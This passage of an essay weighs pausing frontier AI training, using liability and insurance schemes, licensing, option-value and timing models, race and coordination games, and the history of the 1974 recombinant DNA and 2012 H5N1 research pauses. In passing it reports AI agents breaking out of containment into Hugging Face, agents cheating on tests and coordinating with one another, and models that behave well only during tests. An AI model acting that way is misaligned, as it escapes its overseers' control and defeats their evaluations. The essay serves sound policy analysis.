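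Liability may also discourage companies from looking for danger. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that developers who fear lawsuits will investigate and disclose fewer risks, although society relies heavily on them to find those risks. He therefore considers liability alone inadequate and partly "perverse". *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* raises the opposite worry, that lawsuits could end the rapid growth of the American software industry, which has mostly avoided them so far.

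### Insurance and penalties for near misses

A government could partly solve the judgment-proof problem by making developers buy insurance. If the invented developer had to carry $1,000 billion of cover, a fair premium at a 1% risk would be $10 billion, enough to make it cancel the run. At 0.1% the premium would be $1 billion and the run would go ahead. Both decisions are right, although the policy covers only a tenth of the harm. At 0.8%, however, the developer would still go ahead with a run that society should refuse. The premium also gives the developer a reason to show the insurer that its safeguards work.

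No insurer, however, could pay out trillions of dollars, or pay anyone after a disaster that killed most people. Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents, but they have no such records for AI catastrophes. Mandatory minimum insurance would therefore help most with harms that are large but survivable.

The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that liability covers only harms that someone can compensate, while most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that nobody could. He therefore proposes that courts charge companies for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a smaller accident that reveals a larger danger, the court would award punitive damages that reflect the disaster the company had risked, on top of ordinary compensation.

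Suppose that deploying a system carries a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose it also carries a one in ten chance of a minor accident that exposes the danger. A $10 billion penalty after the minor accident would cost the developer $1 billion on average, equal to the expected uninsurable loss it imposes on others. The developer can pay this penalty, but could not pay the full cost of a catastrophe.

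Current law mostly rules out using punitive damages to penalize companies for risking a catastrophe. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes that courts award these damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and that no precedent exists for basing them on harm that didn't happen. In a discussion of the proposal, Weil also accepts that companies might prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. For example, a company could avoid a penalty for data leaks with a better filter, which would do nothing to keep its agents from escaping. He would therefore make the penalty larger when preventing the small accident would also do a lot to prevent the large one.

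The July break-in at Hugging Face fits Weil's description fairly well, but a jury would have had no sound way to estimate the probability it needed to set the penalty. Weil's scheme also works only after a warning accident. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would combine the scheme with strict liability and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argued that liability should be the main instrument of AI policy, not just a way to fill gaps until regulators arrive.

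### Licences

A licence works before anyone is harmed and doesn't depend on how much a company can pay in damages. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a system modelled on aircraft certification, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Outside experts would test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block or withdraw those that failed. The rules would cover only companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

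Aircraft inspectors can examine a finished aircraft, but an examiner assessing a training run before it starts has no model to study and would have to rely on earlier models, the company's security and a forecast of what the run will produce. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals include risk assessments before training, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Examiners would at least have a real model to study during that wait.

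If examiners had reliable tests, a licence would be better than a pause in almost every respect, because it would let safe projects continue. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that licensing may be better than a ban in theory, but that regulators could struggle to write precise enough criteria. A model might also behave well only during tests. The best case for a pause over a licence therefore holds only while nobody can tell safe runs from dangerous ones and researchers have a reasonable chance of learning how.

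### When is waiting worth the cost?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that even people who are indifferent to risk should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step, such as developing a natural area, if they expect to have better information later. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

Suppose that releasing a model has a 95% chance of gaining society $40 billion and a 5% chance of losing it $500 billion, and that nobody can undo the release. Releasing it now gains $13 billion on average. If a year of tests would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, society could wait and release it only if it is safe. That gains $38 billion on average, or about $36 billion after a 5% discount for the delay. But if nobody learns anything during the year, waiting reduces the $13 billion gain to a little over $12 billion. Waiting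 also has no value if the company would release the model whatever the tests showed.

Safety work can reduce a risk as well as reveal it. A pause is then worthwhile if

(fall in the probability of disaster) × (loss from the disaster) > cost of the delay

In a hypothetical case, a six-month pause by every developer would cost the world $150 billion in delayed benefits, and a disaster would cost $20 trillion. The pause is worth it if six months of safety work reduces the probability of disaster from 2% to 1%, which saves $200 billion on average, but not if the probability falls only to 1.9%, which saves $20 billion.

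This test doesn't depend on the starting risk. A fall from 20% to 19.9% is worth no more than a fall from 2% to 1.9%, so a high estimate of the risk doesn't by itself justify a temporary pause, though it might justify never resuming. Amodei makes a related point when he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how companies build the technology.

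The fall in probability must also be net of any risk the pause adds. If the pause in the first example made the restart more dangerous by 0.4 percentage points, the probability would fall by only 0.6 points. The pause would then save 120 billion, less than it costs.

### Lives lost to delay

Much of the harm from delay isn't financial. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, which is about 31 million in six months. Most of those deaths would happen with or without a pause. But if AI would eventually prevent one death in a hundred, reaching that point six months later would mean about 310,000 more deaths. A pause would save that many lives on average if it cut the probability of everyone dying by 0.004 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent all 31 million deaths, a cut of about 0.4 points would offset them.

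Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model counts only people alive today, who have 40 years left on average. He assumes successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching increases their life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone is below 97%.

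He then lets safety work reduce the risk over time. If p₀ is the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

and if the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year and m₁ at about 0.07%. With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these waits:

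| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 1% | None |

The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because rapid progress soon makes the launch fairly safe and very slow progress makes waiting pointless. In the middle row, people launch when the risk is still almost 10%, because by then another year of waiting would lose more life to ordinary deaths than it would save.

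That 10% depends heavily on the 2.5% annual death rate. Bostrom chose it to match an average of 40 remaining years, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, since most people alive today are decades from death. Using 0.8% raises the best wait from 3.2 years to about eight and lowers the risk at launch to about 3%. The model also gives no weight to future generations, whose interests Bostrom leaves for later work. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, but Haggstrom still responded harshly in *Full speed ahead*, calling arguments for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

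In Bostrom's more elaborate models, it is often best to pause for a few months or years after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it fully. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point because researchers could test the real system and use it in their work. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is an argument against pausing training now, unless the next run could produce such a system. It also depends on developers keeping the system contained while they study it, and OpenAI failed to contain much weaker agents in July.

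### Hardware that accumulates during a pause

Chip makers would keep working during a pause. When training resumed, a developer could use all the new hardware at once, and the next model might be much more capable than the last. Astral Codex Ten calls this a compute overhang. Such a jump would be dangerous because researchers would face a model unlike any they had studied, without the series of intermediate models on which they could have found and fixed problems had progress been gradual.

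If the largest affordable run grows fourfold a year (an invented rate), the first run after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much compute as the last one before it. Without the pause, researchers would have studied a model with four times the compute in between. After a six-month pause the jump would be twofold, and after a six-week delay like Anthropic's it would be about 17%, which is too little to worry about. So the objection is much stronger against long pauses than short ones. It also assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same rate when they can't use them for large runs. Some would, since they also need chips to serve customers, but a long halt would probably reduce demand. Better methods could also accumulate during a pause, because researchers can keep developing them with small experiments.

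Bostrom lists several other ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. A pause could also expose people for longer to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce.

### Could anyone use the time?

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. According to Astral Codex Ten, she thought the theoretical work done before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that some of the early theory was right and had anticipated the direction of current research. If Belrose was right, a pause in 2023 would have given researchers more time with models they couldn't learn much from. Amodei still makes this objection to that year's proposal.

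Amodei now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. His change of view is plausible, because a pause on training leaves existing models available and researchers can now study agents that cheat on tests and coordinate with one another. He also wants to give the public more time to debate how society should use the technology, which never required better models.

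But having plenty to study doesn't show how much a year of study would reduce the risk, and nobody, including Amodei, can reliably measure this. His hope that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger implies fast progress on safety, which in Bostrom's formula favours a short delay. If progress were slow, most of the benefit he expects from pacing would disappear. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects the company to notice if it can't. A developer that paused without a way to measure its progress would have the same difficulty deciding afterwards whether the next run was safer than the one it had postponed.

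## Why would developers have to stop together?

Even if a pause by every developer would be worthwhile, any one of them could still have good reasons to keep training. A developer that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, and its pause may not make anyone safer if those rivals build the same model anyway. Whether a joint pause could solve this depends on what each developer would do if it knew the others had stopped. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, distinguish two cases.

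### Two games

Suppose that developers A and B each choose whether to pause or continue. If they make the same choice, they share the market and earn 6 each. If only one continues, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. A catastrophe would hit both, and one run is enough to cause it, so each developer also has an expected loss if either of them continues. (All the numbers are invented.)

If that expected loss is 2 each, these are the results, with A's first:

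| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A continues** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Developer A does better by continuing, whether or not developer B pauses. A gets 8 rather than 6 if B pauses, and 4 rather than 0 if B continues. B is in the same position, so both continue and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to pause don't solve it, because each developer gains by breaking its promise, but a fine of more than 4 for continuing would solve it.

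Now suppose that the expected loss is 5 each:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

A still does better by continuing if B continues, but it now prefers to pause if B pauses, which makes this an assurance game. Once both have paused, neither wants to restart, so they need confidence in each other more than they need fines. A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 80% likely to do the same. If the expected loss were 10, 40% would be enough.

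The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when a developer's own expected loss from a catastrophe exceeds its gain from getting ahead, which is 4 here. Losses to outsiders count only if the developer cares about them. At a 1% risk, the developer in the earlier worked example expects to lose only $0.5 billion. If it could earn more than that by getting ahead, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, however much outsiders stand to lose. A government that counts its citizens' lives has far more to lose, so two governments are more likely than two companies to be in an assurance game.

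The need to stop together also depends on whether a second run adds to the danger. In the tables it doesn't, so a developer that stops alone gives up revenue without reducing the danger. If each run brought its own separate risk, stopping alone would remove part of the danger, and if that risk were large enough, a developer would be better off stopping even while its rival continued.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because developers would continue in either one if they expected their rivals to. Public statements don't help much. In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said that AI development should slow down. A developer in an assurance game would say that, but so would one in a prisoner's dilemma, since it gains most when its rivals stop.

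### Do people cooperate to avoid a shared loss?

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment that put people in a similar situation with real money. Players in groups of six each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

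A player's fair share was €20, which left €20 to keep. In a group that contributed nothing, a player would keep €4 on average at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So at a 10% risk, a group was better off financially contributing nothing. At 90%, success was worth five times as much as doing nothing. Yet only about half of the groups succeeded, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a 2018 study that repeated this version. The prospect of a large, likely and shared loss therefore helps people cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will, even in a group of six who all know the odds.

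The players in that experiment knew exactly how much they had to contribute. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effects of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the danger threshold lay. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes a follow-up with 500 students, which tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes for cooperation to collapse.

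The students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. The number required was 150 on average, but in most versions a computer drew it at random from a range after the students had contributed. Before contributing, the students told one another how much they intended to give.

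| Chips required | Results of the ten groups | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None had any chance of avoiding it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None had any chance of avoiding it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

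Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, as Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted. An expensive chip costs a student €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75. The game therefore changes from an assurance game to a prisoner's dilemma when the range is about 16 chips wide. In the versions with wider ranges, students said they had pledged mainly to get others to contribute.

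The threshold for losing control of AI is also unknown. If developers respond as the students did, each will think its next training run is unlikely to cross it, and will be reluctant to give that run up. Tests that narrowed down where the threshold lies would then encourage cooperation more than further warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be. Alternatively, Barrett and Dannenberg suggest penalising those who don't cooperate, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

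These experiments can't show how likely AI developers are to cooperate. The students were anonymous, had equal resources, played the real game once and knew the odds. AI companies are unequal, disagree about whether there is a threshold at all, and would lose a great deal of income by giving up training runs. But they also deal with one another for years, can sign contracts, are subject to governments and can talk at length. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar experiment in which communication led to better results, though it had no effect on players determined to free-ride.

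### Cutting corners to finish first

Developers that don't stop can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (for "enmity") measures how much it minds losing.

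In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

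The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if e × n is no more than μ. With μ and e both at 1, it is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If e falls to 0.5, it drops to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

Information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and both μ and e set to 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for more openness among AI companies. If a company shows its rivals how careful it is, they may trust it more, but if it also shows them how close they are to catching up, they may speed up. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy, in turn, makes agreements harder to reach.

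At the highest level of enmity in this model, a team considers a rival's success just as bad as a disaster. At lower levels, it considers the disaster worse. The highest level is a better description of a company that would go bankrupt either way than of a country whose population might die.

### Could a moratorium be in a state's own interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. For states, a catastrophe could be far worse than losing the race. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to its rival, while a catastrophe costs both of them C, which can be greater than 1. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Each state's chance of winning depends on its lead or lag, on whether it races, and on how uncertain the technology is.

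Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | A self-interested state's best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause if the rival pauses, otherwise race |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

The middle row is an assurance game. If the loser keeps some of the benefit, so that W is 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state has a large lead, it may pause while the other keeps racing, because the leader will probably win anyway and the laggard's only chance of winning is to take risks.

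The argument depends on a catastrophe hitting the developer as well as its rival. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a blog post about the paper by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, describes this as the main difference from the race to build the atomic bomb. The bomb threatened its target, so finishing first made a country safer, whereas a state that loses control of a superintelligence has created a new rival for itself.

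I find it convincing that a state doesn't have to be altruistic to want a joint pause. The thresholds are much less reliable, because "pause" has an odd meaning in this model. A state that pauses still develops superintelligence, but with maximum safety, and it can still win. With the figures in the table, it wins 18% of the time against an equal rival that races. If a paused state had no chance of winning, a pause by one state would leave the danger unchanged, and no value of C would make it worthwhile, so the bottom row of the table would disappear.

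The 15% is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which many AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is not an estimate of the risk from a race between two states. They acknowledge that their model has only two players, each of which moves once, and that real governments contain many people with competing aims. The paper appeared without peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

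In their blog post, Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and government summits from 2023 and 2024. It shows that many people are worried, but not that any government would give up a lead. Roussel and colleagues concede that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the harms.

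### China and less careful companies

The most common objection to a pause is that others would use it to get ahead. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. It pointed out that the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba had announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

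This is a strong objection to a long pause by American companies alone, but a weaker one to a pause that China would also have to keep. Alibaba's plan shows what a Chinese company does while its American competitors are racing, which is what it should do in an assurance game. The plan doesn't show what China would do if the United States offered to stop. The objection would apply to a proposed joint pause if China refused to join or secretly continued, so its force depends largely on whether each side could check that the other had stopped.

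Neither government seems close to making such an offer. The Trump administration wants American developers to stay ahead of China and has resisted tighter rules, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the same reporters that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" at present. Amodei considers a full pause the hardest kind of international agreement to reach. He thinks it would be easier to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and somewhat harder to agree on testing models before release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argues that a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by slowing down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That may be true if both sides slow down, but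 a country that did so alone could lose a lead of only a few months.

Within one country, the worry is that careful companies will stop and careless ones won't. Suppose a careful company's next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless company's has a 5% chance. If each company is equally likely to finish first, and only the first model matters, the overall risk is 3%. If the careful company pauses, the risk rises to 5%. The pause would help only if the careless company, with no rival close behind, became careful enough to bring its own risk below 3%. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams usually take fewer risks when they have fewer competitors, which is a reason to expect some improvement. But nobody has measured how real companies respond, and a company that is careless by habit might not change.

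### If I don't, someone else will

People who build AI often say that stopping would achieve nothing because somebody else would do the same work. How true this is for a company depends on how many rivals it has. In the simplest version of the race model, with μ and e at 1, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 75% if one of five teams leaves. If one of two teams leaves, the race ends and the risk falls to zero. The model leaves out customers, who would move to the remaining companies and help pay for their next training runs. A company that stops alone therefore delays a dangerous model by at most its lead over the next developer, and perhaps by less.

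A company that stops training can be replaced only because the others continue. If five companies each keep training because the other four will, each is right about the others, but the argument would fail if all five stopped together. Replaceability is therefore a good reason not to rely on unilateral pauses, but it doesn't count against a collective one.

A single researcher is easier to replace than a company. If an employer hires someone 90% as productive, it loses only a tenth of one person's work, plus whatever it lost during the vacancy. The whole industry may lose more. If the new employee came from a rival, that rival now has a vacancy, and so on until somebody enters the field from outside or a post stays empty. When very few people have the necessary skills, one resignation can deprive the industry of nearly a full researcher's work, even though the original employer loses little.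 That is still a small loss for an industry with thousands of researchers.

A resignation can have more effect through publicity than through the loss of the researcher's work. The Times of Israel reports that the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the technology. The timing doesn't prove that the resignation caused their statements, particularly as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. But a replacement could have done that researcher's work without having the same effect on the debate.

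Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe an earlier case. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could start an explosive chain reaction. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. By telling his colleagues, he set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat was right that others could make the same discovery, but he could infer little from this about how soon anyone else would have a weapon. An AI researcher who says that someone else will build a dangerous model should be able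 to say who would build it and how much later.

Replaceability also concerns only the consequences of a person's work. Someone who thinks it is wrong to take part in a dangerous project has a reason to leave even if the project carries on as before.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Selfishness causes most of the trouble in these games, but developers that cared only about the common good could still do too much risky training. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each does so if they judge that it would do more good than harm. Anyone's estimate of the benefits can be too high or too low, so the person who most overestimates them is most likely to act. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released some because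 he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that the true value of an action is −1, so nobody should take it, and that each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. If p is that chance, the probability that at least one of N people makes the mistake is

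P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each person independently has about a 16% chance of misjudging a harmful action as worthwhile and taking it, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. In the same way, a training run that most developers consider too dangerous can still happen if a single developer disagrees.

The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors probably overlap. This makes it less likely that only one of them will be wrong and more likely that all of them will be. The model also leaves out their financial reasons to underestimate the danger.

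One remedy is for each developer to be more cautious when others could act too. In an example where good and bad actions are equally likely, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that one of four people should act only if their estimate of the action's value is above 1, rather than above zero. Another remedy is to vote. With five people and the numbers above, there is a 58% chance that at least one person would wrongly act, but only a 3% chance that a majority would wrongly vote to act. A vote among developers would leave out everyone else who might be harmed and anyone who had already decided not to build such models because of the danger. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems but don't resolve them.

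The curse also works in reverse when a worthwhile pause needs all five developers to agree. If the pause's true value is +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one developer will wrongly refuse. Letting any one developer veto everyone's training would similarly block too many good runs. A collective pause is therefore more likely to work if it doesn't depend on every developer reaching the same judgment.

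Sometimes the person who defies the group is right. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. They accept that history doesn't clearly favour deferring to the group, but argue that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, uses their concession about history against them. For AI training, it also matters whether others could undo the damage if the dissenter was wrong.

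Scientists have sometimes decided as a group whether to proceed with risky research. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its dangers together, so that the scientists least worried about the risks would not decide for everyone.

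## What happened when scientists and states paused risky work before?

Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the 1974 recombinant DNA pause, had already paused work in his own laboratory. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Berg's laboratory planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor telephoned Berg to object. That autumn Berg postponed the risky part of the experiment.

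Nobody else had to stop, and by October 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, had worked with two scientists outside the group, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, to copy frog DNA in bacteria. Berg heard about it only afterwards. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, writes that Berg's group lost its claim to have cloned genes first as a result. Morrow had, however, chosen frog DNA partly to avoid safety objections like those raised against Mertz's plan.

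### Recombinant DNA

The July 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Biologists could continue with all other experiments, but the signatories asked them to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

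The signatories admitted that they were worried about potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that the deferral could prevent some worthwhile experiments. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. An international meeting early the next year would review progress.

Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, it was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so in practice this means that nobody reported a breach. An academic had little to gain from cheating, because scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and a paper on a deferred experiment would have exposed its author. That deterrent does not apply to secret military work. In the same years the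 Soviet Union was setting up a hidden programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons, and Western governments learned its extent only when defectors described it from 1989 onwards.

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the meeting in detail. Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later in 1975. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium to end, and one of the organisers asked him what had changed in six months. Andrew Lewis, a virologist, wanted stricter rules for animal viruses than the rest of his working group did. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation. The warnings made the scientists more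 determined to reach their own agreement.

The next morning Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, asked for a vote on the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone agreed. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the organisers' full proposals. The pause had lasted seven months.

Scientists replaced their pause on recombinant DNA experiments with graded containment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched each kind of experiment to one of four levels of precaution. The lowest level required laboratory coats and banned food from the room. The second added safety cabinets and banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. The third required rooms with lower air pressure than outside and bacteria that would struggle to survive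 elsewhere. The fourth required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. A few experiments, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous microbes, stayed on hold because no existing laboratory seemed safe enough.

The weakened bacteria were perhaps the most useful idea to come out of the meeting. Brenner led a session on them on the second day, and one group of scientists worked late that night to design a safer virus for carrying DNA into bacteria. A pause is easier to end when there is a way to make the work safer, and biologists thought these bacteria could cut the risk by many orders of magnitude.

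The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted its conclusions as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in 1976 and did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978. Some scientists therefore waited more than four years to do experiments they could have started in 1974.

The rules became harder to enforce as commercial interest grew. In November 1974, in the middle of the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods. The two men had agreed only to defer certain experiments, so the application broke no promise. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 and joined a race to clone the insulin gene. The NIH guidelines did not bind privately funded work. In early 1977, Yi reports, a rival team at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team kept working with the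 results for about a month after learning this, and eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules, which covered natural human DNA, by building an artificial insulin gene.

The Asilomar scientists had also left the public out. An activist group, Science for the People, asked them to continue the moratorium until other people had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the request. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then got Harvard and MIT to stop some of the riskier experiments while a board of eight citizens studied the matter. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the council let the work resume in February 1977 under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's.

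None of the disasters people feared in 1974 has happened. This doesn't show whether the precautions prevented them or the danger was never there, and Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge the conference by what scientists learned later. By 1977 many biologists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. Biologists could answer some of the questions only by doing the forbidden experiments. Gans raises the same problem about AI, though biologists could do most of these experiments inside a sealed laboratory.

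### Altered viruses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work.

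The researchers agreed not to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and not to experiment with the viruses they had already altered. Other flu research continued. According to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), Fouchier acknowledged that they were worried the government would stop the work if they didn't pause it themselves. NIH, which had funded both studies, promised to observe the pause too. Few laboratories did this kind of work, and most depended on a handful of public funders, so it would have been difficult to restart in secret.

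Michael Osterholm, who sat on the American government's biosecurity advisory board, warned that 60 days was too short to agree on an international plan, and he was right. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended extending the pause until national authorities had settled the safety conditions, and the researchers agreed to an extension with no end date.

In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), who had led the pause, argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide. The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over because its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others" (quoted in CIDRAP News, *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*).

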